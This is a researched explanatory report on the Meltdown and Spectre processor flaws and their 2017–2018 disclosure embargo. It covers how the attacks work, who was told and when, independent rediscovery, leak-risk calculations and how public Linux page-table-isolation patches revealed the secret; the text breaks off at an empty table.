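# The Meltdown and Spectre disclosure embargo of 2017–2018: who kept the secret, who was left out and why it ended early

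## What the flaws were and how a disclosure embargo works

Meltdown and Spectre are security flaws in the design of modern computer processors. They let a program read data that the processor should keep from it, such as other programs' passwords and encryption keys. Jann Horn, a researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, privately reported the first of them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Those companies and a growing group of others kept the finding secret for seven months while they prepared fixes. Under such an agreement, called an embargo, everyone who knows of a finding keeps it confidential until a set date so that the fixes can come first. The embargo was due to end on 9 January 2018, but Google published on 3 January because outsiders had begun to work out what the fixes were for.

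### The trace that speculative execution leaves

A processor works much faster than main memory, so it keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast store on the chip. Fetching a value from main memory typically takes more than 100 processor cycles, according to Horn (2018), whose technical report made the details of the flaws public.

Processors work ahead while they wait for data from memory. Suppose a program has to check that a number is below a limit, but the limit hasn't arrived from memory yet. The processor predicts the result from earlier results of the same check and starts executing the instructions that would come next, which is called speculative execution. This saves time if the prediction was right. If it was wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path, so the speculative work doesn't change the program's own data.

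A processor undoes the results of instructions it abandons, but the data they fetched stay in the cache. Chip designers assumed that the undoing made these instructions harmless. But a program can find out what is in the cache by timing its loads, because loads from the cache are faster than loads from main memory.

*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) uses a small program to show how such a trace can carry a whole byte. The program sets aside 256 pages of memory, one for each possible value of a byte. Each page is 4,096 bytes long, and none is in the cache at the start. The program then raises an error on purpose, so that the operating system takes over and the program's next line should never run. That line multiplies a byte by 4,096 and reads the memory at that distance from the start of the first page. In the test the byte was 84. The processor carried out the read before it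 dealt with the error, then threw the result away, but page 84 was now in the cache. When the researchers timed a read from each page, only page 84 came back fast, which gave them the byte. They spread the values over whole pages because processors also fetch data near whatever a program has just read, but never across a page boundary, so a neighbouring page could not give a false signal.

An attack replaces the non-secret byte in this toy version with one the attacker has no right to read. The two flaws differ in how the attacker gets the processor to access that byte.

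### Meltdown

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and ordinary programs must not read its memory. In 2017 the main operating systems kept the kernel's memory mapped into every running program's address space, because that made switching between program and kernel fast, and relied on the processor to block access.

When a program tries to read a byte of kernel memory on an affected chip, the processor eventually raises an error. Before it does, it runs the next few instructions using the forbidden byte, and those instructions leave the same kind of trace as in the toy example. Horn inferred from the chips' behaviour that the processor supplies the data immediately and checks permission at the same time, because waiting for the check would slow it down.

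Linux and Apple's OS X mapped all of the machine's physical memory into the kernel, so a program that could read kernel memory could read everything in memory, including other programs' data. Lipp and colleagues did this at up to 503 kilobytes a second, or a gigabyte in a little over half an hour. The attack does not depend on a software bug or a particular operating system. They demonstrated it on Intel chips going back to 2010 and left open whether other makers' chips had the flaw, which mainly affected Intel's. Page table isolation, which hides the kernel's memory from running programs, was available as a mitigation, meaning a change that blocks an attack without removing the underlying flaw.

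### Spectre

A Spectre attack gets another program, the victim, to read its own data at the wrong moment and leave a trace of it, without interfering with the permission check. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) explained the simplest form in *Spectre Attacks* with two lines of code. The first line checks that a number supplied from outside is smaller than the length of a list. The second uses that number to look up an entry in the list, then uses that entry to look up a place in a second list.

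The attacker first sends valid numbers until the processor learns to predict that the check will succeed. Then the attacker sends a number far beyond the end of the list when the list's length is not in the cache. Acting on its prediction, the processor fetches the byte at that position in the victim's memory and uses it to choose a place in the second list, which enters the cache. Once the length arrives, the processor backs out, but that place remains in the cache and the attacker can recover the byte by timing.

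This is variant 1 in Horn's numbering. In variant 2, the attacker instead interferes with the processor's predictions of where jumps in a program lead, so that the victim briefly runs code of the attacker's choosing. Horn used it from inside a virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents, to read the kernel memory of the physical machine underneath. The attack read around 1,500 bytes a second, after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. Meltdown is variant 3.

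Spectre is harder to carry out than Meltdown, since the attacker must find or plant suitable code in each victim. Horn had not found any existing code with the variant 1 pattern that he could exploit, so he used a Linux facility that runs small programs supplied by users. But Spectre affects a wider range of chips. Kocher and colleagues confirmed it on chips from Intel and AMD and on Arm-based chips in popular phones. They also wrote JavaScript code, the kind web pages run, that read the memory of the browser running it. Page table isolation does not protect against Spectre.

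When the flaws were made public, it was not yet clear whose chips were at risk. Eight days later, on 11 January 2018, AMD announced that its processors were susceptible to both Spectre variants. It had earlier put its risk from one of them at "near zero", but it maintained that its position had not changed, according to Fortune's *AMD Chips Vulnerable to Both Variants of Spectre Security Flaw* (2018).

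### Who had to act

No single company could fix all the flaws. Each of the three variants needed its own protection, according to Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018).

Operating system makers had to protect against Meltdown, since only they could remove the kernel's memory from a program's view. Microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that its maker can update after sale, apparently could not fix Meltdown, though Intel did prepare microcode updates for variant 2 of Spectre. Browser makers had to deal with hostile JavaScript, and some Google Chrome users had to take steps of their own. Cloud providers were the most exposed because they run strangers' programs side by side on one machine. They had to protect the underlying machines, and some of their customers also had to update their own systems running on those machines.

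The fixes also had to reach users. Intel (2018) wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives that it sells mainly components and depends on its customers to get security updates to the people who use the finished computers. A computer maker is a downstream vendor, meaning that its product contains another company's component and inherits that component's flaws.

### Why the fix comes before publication

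Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it once fixes exist. Fixes come first because a good description of a flaw also shows attackers how to exploit it. Attackers can start on the day of publication, while users without a patch can do little except switch their machines off. In its letter, Intel argued that companies should mitigate a flaw as quickly as they can and, in the meantime, keep exploitable information from people who would misuse it.

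An embargo normally has a deadline, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry. Project Zero's standard practice is to give a vendor 90 days and then publish the flaw.

The argument for waiting assumes that nobody hostile will find the flaw in the meantime. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because malicious actors may discover the flaw independently. The embargo would then protect those attackers, since their targets would not know what to guard against. Intel told the committee that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting Meltdown or Spectre. That supports the decision to wait, though an attack that only reads memory may leave few traces.

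### One vendor is easy, many are hard

When a flaw sits in one company's product, a researcher reports it to that company, the company fixes the product, and both publish on the same day. Two parties hold the secret, and the company that writes the fix also decides when to ship it. The older international disclosure standards mostly address this case. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, covers cases in which many organisations must act before publication.

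An embargo is hard to run partly because companies have to work in sequence. A computer maker cannot test a microcode update until the chip maker has written it, so it needs to know about the flaw later than the chip maker does, but early enough to do its part. FIRST also warns vendors that when one of them publishes a fix, it can disclose the same flaw in others' products. Vendors then have to release their fixes together, once the slowest is ready.

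Each additional party can also leak. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, a guide from the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps vendors handle shared flaws, gives a formula for the chance of secrecy. If each party independently has a probability *p* of leaking, the chance that all *n* parties keep the secret is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 99 per cent for ten parties, about 90 per cent for a hundred and 37 per cent for a thousand. A disclosure can involve that many parties. The centre notified 1,643 vendors of a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, and with the same *p* the chance that they would all keep the secret is 19 per cent.

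The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If the risk per party were 1 in 100, a leak would be about as likely with a hundred parties as with a thousand in the guide's example. The formula also has no term for time or for outsiders who discover the secret on their own.

CERT/CC advises keeping embargoes short. It considers this more reliable than limiting the number of participants, since reaching every affected vendor often means involving many. It concedes that rushing can lead to incomplete or incorrect patches. It also asks how a coordinator that tells one service provider early can fairly refuse to tell the next. Intel, by contrast, defended limiting the number of participants. It argued to the House committee that telling more technology companies was unlikely to have produced mitigations faster and would have raised the risk of the finding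 becoming public before the agreed date.

### The calendar of the embargo

The processor embargo ran longer than Project Zero's standard deadline. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* summarises letters in which the companies involved told the House committee that Project Zero had extended the deadline after consulting them, because the flaws and their mitigations were complex. AMD recalled two extensions, the first to 3 January 2018 and the second to 9 January, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. By that account, Google published on 3 January, the date set by the first extension.

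The embargo also expanded to cover Meltdown. Horn's first report covered only the Spectre variants. Project Zero had discussed whether a program could read kernel memory directly but thought it unlikely. It later tested the idea and reported Meltdown before 28 July.

Computer makers learned of variant 2 only on 29 November, from a confidential Intel advisory described in SearchSecurity's *Intel Spectre vulnerability memo raises questions of OEM disclosures*. Four weeks later, AMD engineer Lendacky (2017) explained on a public Linux mailing list, in *x86/cpu, x86/pti*, why AMD's chips did not need page table isolation. The Register used that email and the public patches to reconstruct much of the flaw in *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018).

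| Date | Days since first report | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | 0 | Horn reports the first flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm | Horn |
| 7 August 2017 | 67 | Project Zero grants an extension | SearchSecurity |
| 30 August 2017 | 90 | The usual 90 days would have run out | Intel, for the 90-day rule |
| 29 November 2017 | 181 | Intel's confidential memo to computer makers | SearchSecurity |
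| 26 December 2017 | 208 | AMD engineer's public email | Lendacky |
| 2 January 2018 | 215 | Press report on the flaw | The Register |
| 3 January 2018 | 216 | Google publishes | Google |
| 9 January 2018 | 222 | Agreed date of publication | Google |

The embargo lasted 216 of the 222 days finally planned, 126 days longer than Project Zero would normally have waited before publishing. The early end was awkward because Microsoft had scheduled maintenance and reboots of its Azure cloud for 10 January, and Amazon had told its cloud customers to expect a major security update on 5 January. Computer makers had 35 days between Intel's memo and publication instead of the planned 41.

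## Who was told, and who found the flaws independently

Horn's email of 1 June 2017 went only to three chip makers. He had asked Robert Swiecki, an older Google colleague whose computer he had borrowed for some of his tests, how to approach them, according to *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018). The email included a working Spectre exploit for Intel and AMD chips and gave reasons to worry about Arm's.

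Horn included only enough detail to get the companies' attention. As The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018) recounts, he asked each chip maker to work out its own exposure and to notify any other company that might be affected. He also asked them not to "share information unnecessarily" and said he had not told other parts of Google.

Intel, AMD and Arm decided who else to tell about the flaws. Matt Linton of Google's incident response team said on a conference panel that they "owned the embargo" (SearchSecurity, *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process*, 2018). The three companies had to tell everyone whose help they needed and as few others as possible.

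### How the group grew

Arm had the clearest rule. It licenses designs to companies that sell chips, and sells none itself. Some of these companies, its "architecture partners", design their own processors for Arm's architecture, so Arm cannot know whether a particular product has a flaw. Arm told them within ten days so that they could check. "Implementation partners" manufacture chips from finished Arm designs, and Arm told them only in January 2018. Arm's chief marketing officer explained to a US Senate committee that these partners did not need to write their own mitigations (*Testimony of Joyce Kim*, 2018). That is a good reason to leave them out while engineers are writing the fixes, but a weaker one for leaving them out of preparations to install them. When a fourth variant emerged later in 2018, Arm gave the affected implementation partners about a month's notice.

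Companies that write operating systems or run clouds learned of the flaws next. Intel told Microsoft soon after it heard from Horn, according to the Daily Herald's *Inside the semiconductor industry's meltdown*. The chip makers also told Amazon and Apple, according to SC Media's *Intel tells committee it followed industry standards with Spectre/Meltdown reveal*, which draws on the companies' letters to the House committee. AMD seems to have had no part in this, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* reports that it agreed to Google's deadlines and told no other parties.

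Linton's incident response team at Google did not learn of the flaws until mid-July, 45 days after the first report. The chip makers had assumed that Horn had already alerted the right people at Google, although he had written that he had not told the rest of the company. Google ran one of the largest clouds at risk, and it had lost half of the 90 days that Project Zero normally allows before disclosure. Linton later recommended telling each participant who else knows, which would probably have exposed the mistake within days.

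For the first five months, most companies dealt with the chip makers and hardly at all with one another. Eric Doerr of Microsoft's Security Response Center, on the same panel, called this a hub-and-spoke system. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat, which sells a commercial version of Linux, said that chip makers don't like to share information even among themselves. The arrangement limited what any one company could leak, but it also made gaps hard to notice. The joint effort did not cover web browsers until late October, about ten weeks before the agreed disclosure date, when Microsoft told the other companies that it had written a working browser exploit.

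In early November the chip makers, the researchers and a few affected companies met in person. Doerr called the meeting a turning point, and Linton said that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another". Doerr was particularly struck that Paul Turner, a Google engineer, explained Retpoline, the software defence he had devised against variant 2 of Spectre, to Microsoft and other competitors. These are the recollections of participants, who spoke kindly of one another, but the panel was also frank about its own failures.

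Red Hat officially learned of the flaws at the end of November, after that meeting. Robinson said he then had to argue hard to include other commercial Linux companies, whose engineers helped write the fixes. Several projects and hosting companies were never included.

The computer makers heard at about the same time. Intel told the House committee that it had notified companies in two stages. It first told a core group, which developed the mitigations. Once that work was far enough along, it told certain customers, including computer makers and cloud providers. They received only the information they needed to install the mitigations and had to agree to keep it confidential until 9 January 2018.

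Intel's 11-page memo of 29 November, for example, went out under a nondisclosure agreement. Recipients had to encrypt any sensitive details when they asked a question, requested technical information or proposed coordinating with other parties, according to The Register's *Intel alerted computer makers to chip flaws on Nov 29*. SearchSecurity found in a revised copy of the memo that Intel did not provide the first microcode updates for variant 2 until 24 December. The computer makers therefore had 35 days' notice, but had any microcode for only the last ten.

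On the day of the memo, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold company shares worth $25 million before tax, about half of his holding. Intel denied any impropriety and said he had arranged the sale in October under a standard plan. By then Intel had known of the flaws for four months, so the plan's date doesn't rule out impropriety. Intel's share price fell by at least 8 per cent when the news broke.

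Microsoft gave several antivirus makers advance notice so that they could avoid compatibility problems with its patches, according to Silicon Republic. Doerr thought that by the end thousands of people across the industry were working on the fixes, and found it "honestly shocking" that the secret had lasted so long.

The participants disagreed about who belonged in the group. Linton said Google tries to use objective criteria, which in this case covered people who maintain operating systems or virtual machine software, design chips, or write certain kernel drivers. Robinson would have included anyone who could add value, though not everyone needed the full details. Both tests select people who can help write a fix. Art Manion, who led vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, described a third tier in his Senate evidence (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). After the original makers and the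 downstream vendors, a coordinator may in rare cases need to tell major service providers and those who protect critical infrastructure. In this case the cloud companies got early notice, but public bodies did not.

### Who set the date

On 24 January 2018 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce sent Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft nine questions, including which company had proposed the embargo.

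The companies broadly agreed that it was Project Zero, according to SecurityWeek. Google described itself as a neutral party that finds flaws and reports them. It told the committee that it lets the companies whose products have the flaw decide whom to inform, and that it does not analyse the risk from other companies' vulnerabilities. Most of the other software companies pointed to the chip makers.

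Google controlled how long the embargo lasted, and the chip makers controlled who was in it. These decisions are hard to make separately, because a larger group can finish the fixes sooner but is more likely to leak. By the companies' own accounts, nobody was responsible for checking whether everyone who needed a fix would have one by the agreed date.

In their letters, the companies attributed the extension of 7 August to complexity, and Project Zero's public issue tracker records only a "deadline grace". Turner said in the Google Cloud Platform Podcast's *CPU Vulnerability Security with Matt Linton and Paul Turner* that users needed mitigations from suppliers at several levels, and that the companies could not have deployed them all within 90 days.

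Later events support this. The 90 days would have run out on 30 August, when browsers were not yet part of the effort and neither Red Hat nor the computer makers knew about the flaws. Publishing then would have left most users without protection. But the group had caused some of the delay, since Google's responders weren't told for half of the 90 days. The extension also didn't speed everything up. Intel sent its memo to computer makers 114 days after Project Zero granted the extension. Intel says it waited until the mitigations were developed enough to pass on.

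The companies chose 9 January partly because it was the day of Microsoft's monthly security update. The Verge noted that the date also fell during the Consumer Electronics Show, a large trade fair, which might have softened the bad news.

### Fogh's failed experiment

On 28 July 2017, while at most about a dozen companies were working on the fixes, Anders Fogh published *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017), an account of his attempt at what is now called Meltdown. He explained why a program might be able to read kernel memory and reported that he had failed to do it. Fogh was a malware researcher at the security firm G DATA Advanced Analytics and studied processors mostly in his spare time.

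Fogh tried an attack with the same structure as Meltdown, a forbidden read followed by a second load that depended on the result. He put 300 additions in front of them, each of which had to wait for the one before, to give both time to run before the processor raised the error.

He first tested whether the second load left a trace in the cache. Over 1,000 runs on an Intel chip, with the ten slowest removed, reading the test address afterwards took 71 cycles on average, compared with 286 without the second load. The processor had therefore carried out that load and brought the address into the cache, even though it later cancelled the instruction.

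Fogh then tested whether the value read from kernel memory reached the second load. He picked a kernel address that contained the number 4,096. If the processor passed that number on, the second load would land one page past its original address, which would then be slow to read. Instead, the original address was fast to read, and the one a page further along was not in the cache. He concluded that the chip performed the forbidden read but did not pass on the result.

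Fogh had found that a processor keeps working after a forbidden read and that the abandoned work leaves a trace a program can measure. Both are among the things the Meltdown attack needs. Meltdown later showed that many Intel chips also pass on the data from such a read. In his post, Fogh wrote that he felt he had opened a "Pandora's box" and mentioned unfinished work that pointed towards Spectre. The post got little reaction at the time.

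Fogh has stressed that Horn made his report before the post appeared and had no access to Fogh's work.

### The teams that succeeded

Fogh had been trying to interest others in the idea for a year. In August 2016 he discussed it late into the night with Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology in Austria, while they were sharing a hotel room at a security conference in Las Vegas. That November he raised it with Michael Schwarz, also from Graz, and in March 2017 he pitched it to the Graz team in person. They were busy and doubted the idea. Gruss thought chip makers would have caught such an obvious hole in testing.

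The Graz team changed its mind in the autumn, when Google, Amazon and Microsoft suddenly began putting a lot of work into KAISER, the Linux patch that Graz had published that summer to address a lesser problem. Some of the developers did not explain why they wanted their changes. Schwarz and his colleagues suspected that the companies were hiding a much more serious attack, and on Sunday 3 December they got such an attack working.

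Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer at the German firm Cyberus Technology, found the flaw by working from Fogh's post. He spent part of an evening in late November trying to make sense of it with friends in Dresden, then went home and wrote code to test it. By two in the morning he had results that supported Fogh's idea. Cyberus reported its findings to Intel around the same time as the Graz team.

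Paul Kocher left the chip company Rambus in 2017 and began studying how processor makers trade security for speed. Linton places his and his co-authors' discovery of Spectre a few months after Horn's. By Linton's account, they had not noticed all the differences between variants 1 and 2, so they gave one name to what Horn had reported as two variants, which suggests that they worked separately.

Nobody in the embargo told any of these teams about the flaws, so all the discoveries were independent in the usual sense, but to different degrees. Graz had a clue from the embargo itself, and Cyberus had a published description of most of the attack. Kocher's group is the clearest case of independent discovery.

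### Why so many arrived at once

The flaws had been in processors for about two decades, and several groups found them within months of each other. Kocher called this "a crazy coincidence", a remark repeated in Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work*. Fogh disagreed. Two days after the flaws became public, he argued in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (Fogh, 2018) that the bug was ripe for discovery. He compared processor research to mapping unknown territory, where everyone starts from the same published map and so people reach the same frontier at the same time.

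Fogh traced the research leading up to Meltdown, which began around 2005 with work on leaks through the cache. A 2013 paper showed that when a program tries to read kernel memory, the processor does much of the work before raising the error, which lets the program learn how the kernel is laid out. Two papers in 2016 showed that the processor does even more of this work than people had thought. Another paper found that the circuits that predict a program's next steps leak information, and Felix Wilhelm extended that result to the software that runs virtual machines. By the end of 2016, Fogh wrote, Meltdown was "surrounded on all sides", although most researchers did not believe there was anything left to find.

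The shared literature explains why these people were looking at the same small part of a processor, and Horn's own story fits that explanation better than it fits coincidence. Although Gruss said that Horn had worked "from scratch" while the other teams had clues, Horn knew the Graz group's research on timing. His breakthrough came after Wilhelm, by then a colleague at Google in Zurich, pointed him to work Wilhelm had done earlier. Chance may explain the exact months in which they found the flaws.

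This is a problem for an embargo, which cannot remove the published research that led to the finding. The companies also could not ask academics to stop working in the area without drawing attention to it.

### How Intel brought the discoverers in

The Graz team waited nine days for a reply to its report. During that time it had a working exploit, and Intel had not asked it to keep quiet. When someone from Intel spoke to Schwarz, he learned that the company already knew. Intel thanked him, told him his finding was top secret and gave him the exact day he could talk about it.

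According to the Daily Herald, Intel was at first reluctant to let Graz and Cyberus contribute, and put them in touch with the other researchers only after they pressed. Ten researchers then talked by Skype every two days, worked through Christmas and agreed to publish their updates at the same time.

Intel could make computer makers sign an agreement before telling them about the flaws, but it had no such leverage over outside discoverers such as the Graz team, who already knew. The team kept to a disclosure date that others had chosen, although it had expected the usual 90 days to work on comprehensive fixes and got about three weeks.

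Even Horn, the first to discover the flaws, may have heard little from Intel. He told an audience in Zurich that Intel did not contact him for months after his report, then called in early December to say that other researchers had reported the same flaws. Aaron Stein, a Google spokesman, said that Horn and Project Zero had been in regular touch with Intel. Neither man has offered a way to reconcile the two accounts. Doerr and Linton both later advised companies to keep discoverers involved throughout.

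In April 2018 Kocher said on a panel that embargoes for hardware bugs are "something we don't know how to do", as SecureWorld (2018) reported.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Two 2017 studies tried to measure how likely someone else is to find the same flaw within a given time, and got very different results.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, for flaws that were unknown to the vendors when the collectors found them. It estimated that, for a typical stockpile, someone else finds and makes public about 5.7 per cent of the flaws within a year, and less than 1 per cent within 90 days.

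In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 4,300 serious flaws in widely used software, including Chrome, Firefox and Android. They searched the projects' own records for reports that developers had marked as duplicates. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the flaws were found independently at least twice within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20 per cent within 90 days.

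Much of the gap comes from differences in the data available to each study. Ablon and Bogart counted a second discovery only if it became public, so they missed anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues could see duplicate reports that were never published. Their records come from projects that invite reports and often pay for them, so many people search the same code with similar tools. The RAND exploits came from specialists who presumably preferred flaws that others would not find, since a secret exploit loses its value once the vendor fixes the flaw.

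*Taking Stock* probably undercounts too, because people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out, and attackers who find one don't report it. Neither study covers processors.

If the chance of rediscovery stayed constant over the year, the RAND rate would give roughly a 3 per cent chance over the 216 days of the embargo, and the other study's rates would give roughly 9 to 12 per cent. At least three other groups found one or both of the flaws before publication. The rates are averages over hundreds or thousands of flaws, so they are a poor guide to a flaw that several research groups are already approaching. The companies could have noticed from Fogh's post, which appeared ten days before Project Zero extended the deadline, that this was such a case.

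### A toy calculation

One way to add time to CERT/CC's formula is to give every organisation the same chance *q* of leaking in any month. If *n* organisations hold the secret for *t* months and leak independently, the chance that it survives is (1 − *q*)ⁿᵗ. For a given *q*, that chance depends only on the number of organisation-months, *n* times *t*.

These figures are invented, though they roughly follow the shape of the embargo from July 2017. Suppose that *q* is 0.5 per cent. Ten organisations know for five months, which makes 50 organisation-months, and the secret has about a 78 per cent chance of surviving that stage. Sixty organisations then know for another 1.25 months, which adds 75 organisation-months, and the chance of surviving that stage is about 69 per cent. The chance of surviving both is about 53 per cent, and the last five or six weeks carry more risk than the five months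 before them.

| Monthly leak chance *q* | Ten organisations throughout | Ten, then sixty | Sixty from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 88% | 69% |
| 0.5% | 73% | 53% | 15% |
| 1% | 53% | 28% | 2% |

*Toy calculation: chance that no organisation leaks in 6.25 months.*

By the same formula, if the sixty organisations had been told a month sooner, with the same end date and *q* at 0.5 per cent, the chance of keeping the secret would have fallen from 53 to 42 per cent. Whether the extra month would have justified that risk depends on what the computer makers could have done with it. They could have done little testing if Intel had no microcode to give them.

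Nobody knows the value of *q*. Manion told the Senate committee that he knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. That is well under one case in a thousand, which suggests that 0.5 per cent a month for each organisation is too high for ordinary flaws. However, many leaks may go unnoticed, and most cases involve fewer parties and less valuable secrets. Manion thought that a case of this size was unlikely to stay secret through a long embargo.

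The formula leaves out the correlation between leaks. In 2017 the companies met, shared documents and worked on the same patches, so one careless message could expose several of them at once. For a given *q*, this bunching makes it more likely that nothing leaks at all. It also makes adding a company less risky if its people would have been in the same meetings anyway. The formula also leaves out leaks that reveal only part of the secret. According to Digital Guardian, rumours of a serious hardware problem were going round at the Black Hat security conference in the summer of 2017, but they carried few details and the embargo went on.

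The formula also omits independent discovery. Including it at the average rates from the two studies would lower the 53 per cent only to between 48 and 52 per cent, but the rate for these flaws was plainly much higher. A second discovery does not have to end an embargo, however. Graz and Cyberus reported to Intel and joined the embargo, so in the formula they count as two more organisations that could leak.

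Finally, outsiders can infer a flaw from its public fix. This risk depends on how much of the repair work is visible, and Linux developers work in the open. Even if every company in the group had stayed silent (*q* = 0), observers could have learned where to look from the patches.

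## The public Linux fix and the early end of the embargo

Outsiders learned of the flaw from patches that added page table isolation, the protection against Meltdown, to the Linux kernel. Developers discussed the patches on public mailing lists from the end of October 2017, ten weeks before the planned announcement. They could work in the open because university researchers had already published an early form of the fix for a smaller problem.

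### Why every page table included the kernel

Programs use virtual addresses, and the processor translates each one into a physical location on the memory chips on every read or write. Each program has a page table, which holds its translations. An entry covers one page of memory, usually 4,096 bytes, and gives the page's physical location and some permission bits, one of which keeps ordinary programs out of the kernel's pages.

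The page table is a tree, because a flat list of every possible address would be enormous. *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* (Corbet, 2017) describes four levels on most large machines of the time. To find a page, the processor follows entries from the top level down. It keeps recent translations in a small separate cache, the translation lookaside buffer, so that it rarely has to go through the whole tree. Switching to a different page table normally empties that buffer, so the processor has to look up translations again.

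A program hands control to the kernel whenever it reads a file or sends data over a network. With separate page tables, each of these system calls would require switching tables on the way in and again on the way out. Linux therefore put the kernel into every program's page table from the beginning and relied on the permission bit to protect it. According to *KAISER* (2017), an article on the Linux news site LWN, kernel developer Ingo Molnar separated the two in 2003 to give each a full four gigabytes of addresses. Some distributors shipped his version, but the slowdown kept it out of the main kernel.

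### What page table isolation changes

Page table isolation gives each program two page tables. While the program runs, the processor uses a reduced table that covers all the program's own memory but only a small part of the kernel, mainly the code that switches between the two tables, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Table Isolation (PTI)* page. When the program makes a system call, that code switches the processor to the second table, which includes the whole kernel. The kernel switches back before the program resumes. The second table takes up little space because only its top level is a copy, and the two tables share most of the lower levels.

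This stops Meltdown because the attack works only if the processor translates a kernel address and fetches the data before acting on the permission bit. If the page table has no entry for that address, the processor has no location to fetch from.

The full table includes the program's memory as well as the kernel's, so if the kernel failed to switch back, the program would run normally with the kernel exposed, and the mistake might go unnoticed for some time. According to Corbet, the developers marked the program's memory as non-executable in the full table, so that a program that starts running with the wrong table crashes immediately.

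The researchers' original patch left all of the kernel's stacks, its scratch space for each program's calls, in the reduced table. Gruss, Hansen and Gregg acknowledge in *Kernel Isolation* (2018) that this could have exposed the stacks' contents to Meltdown. Linux developers replaced them in that table with small entry stacks, which the kernel uses only briefly and which hold much less data.

The slowdown depends on how often a program calls the kernel. Gregg worked at Netflix, where the busiest services were databases making around 50,000 system calls a second on each processor. At that rate, Gruss and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 2.6 per cent, or roughly half a microsecond a call. The slowdown fell to 1.1 per cent on processors that don't have to empty the buffer because they can label each stored translation with the page table it came from. At more than 10 million calls a second,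 which real programs are unlikely to approach, the test ran over 800 per cent slower.

Those measurements came later. In December 2017 Corbet estimated the slowdown at about 5 per cent, and on 2 January The Register reported 5 to 30 per cent, depending on the task and the processor. Its report also included a test in which a database slowed down by 17 to 23 per cent. The test query did almost no work of its own, so the switching probably accounted for much of its running time.

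Even a 5 per cent slowdown is large when it affects every computer that runs Linux. LWN wrote in November that, not long before, kernel developers would not have considered a security patch that slowed computers that much. It attributed the change in attitude to a growing belief that a hardened kernel was "no longer optional".

### A fix for a smaller leak

Kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR) loads a modern kernel at a random place in its address range each time the computer starts, so that an attacker who has found another bug does not know which addresses to target. By 2017 researchers had several ways round it. A processor refuses a program's attempt to read a kernel address, but the time this takes depends slightly on whether the page table has an entry for that address. In one attack, which a reader summarised under LWN's article, the refusal took 12,282 cycles with an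 entry and 12,307 without. By repeating the measurement, a program could work out where the kernel was, though it could not read anything there.

The Graz group, which later found Meltdown, proposed removing the entries. They were discussing their patch on the kernel's public mailing list by 6 May 2017, in the thread *x86_64* (2017), almost four weeks before Horn's first report to the chip makers. They called it KAISER, short for "kernel address isolation to have side-channels efficiently removed". The name also refers to the emperor penguin (*Kaiserpinguin* in German), because the Linux mascot is a penguin. In June they reported in *KASLR is Dead* (Gruss, Lipp and colleagues, 2017) that KAISER stopped every timing attack of this kind that worked on recent Intel chips. The code was a proof of concept, developed mainly on virtual machines and one model of processor.

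In his report to the chip makers, which Exploit Database reproduces, Horn described how KAISER worked and suspected that it might also block variant 3, the flaw now called Meltdown. He did not know how much flushing of buffers and caches that would require. So the companies had a possible fix that was already public, along with a published reason to adopt it.

Dave Hansen, an Intel engineer, posted a heavily modified version of the KAISER patch at the end of October. In a revision from 8 November, *x86, kaiser* (Hansen, 2017), he credited the Graz team and called the patch "a countermeasure against side channel attacks against kernel virtual memory". That description accurately covered both the published KASLR leak and Meltdown, which was still secret. Intel had known about Meltdown since the summer, but the public explanations mentioned only KASLR. It isn't clear who, if anyone, decided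 to use the smaller problem as cover.

The cover let many of the best kernel developers test and rewrite the patches in public without being invited into the embargo, though some of them later complained about how the companies had kept them apart. By 20 December the series was at version 163. Corbet wrote that any remaining bugs would not be due to a lack of "experienced eyeballs".

Microsoft and Apple develop their kernels privately, so they could write their own versions without explaining them publicly. According to Gruss and colleagues, Microsoft designed its version only against attacks like Meltdown and did not try to protect KASLR. Apple included its version in macOS 10.13.2, released in December. Despite this privacy, Alex Ionescu, an expert on operating system kernels, noticed in November that test versions of Windows had begun to split their page tables.

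### The signs before Christmas

Outsiders could tell that something odd was going on. Soon after Hansen's patches appeared, LWN observed that they had "emerged nearly fully formed" and were on a fast track. The next day, 16 November, a reader replied that he could not see why hiding kernel addresses had suddenly become important enough to spend so much processing time on it. The embargo lasted nearly seven more weeks.

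More signs followed over the next month. *Understanding the Meltdown and Spectre Vulnerabilities* (2018), by the security intelligence company Flashpoint, lists several. Another came when Thomas Gleixner, a senior kernel developer, took over the patches and reworked them in *x86/kpti* (Gleixner, 2017).

| Date in 2017 | What anyone could see | What it suggested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
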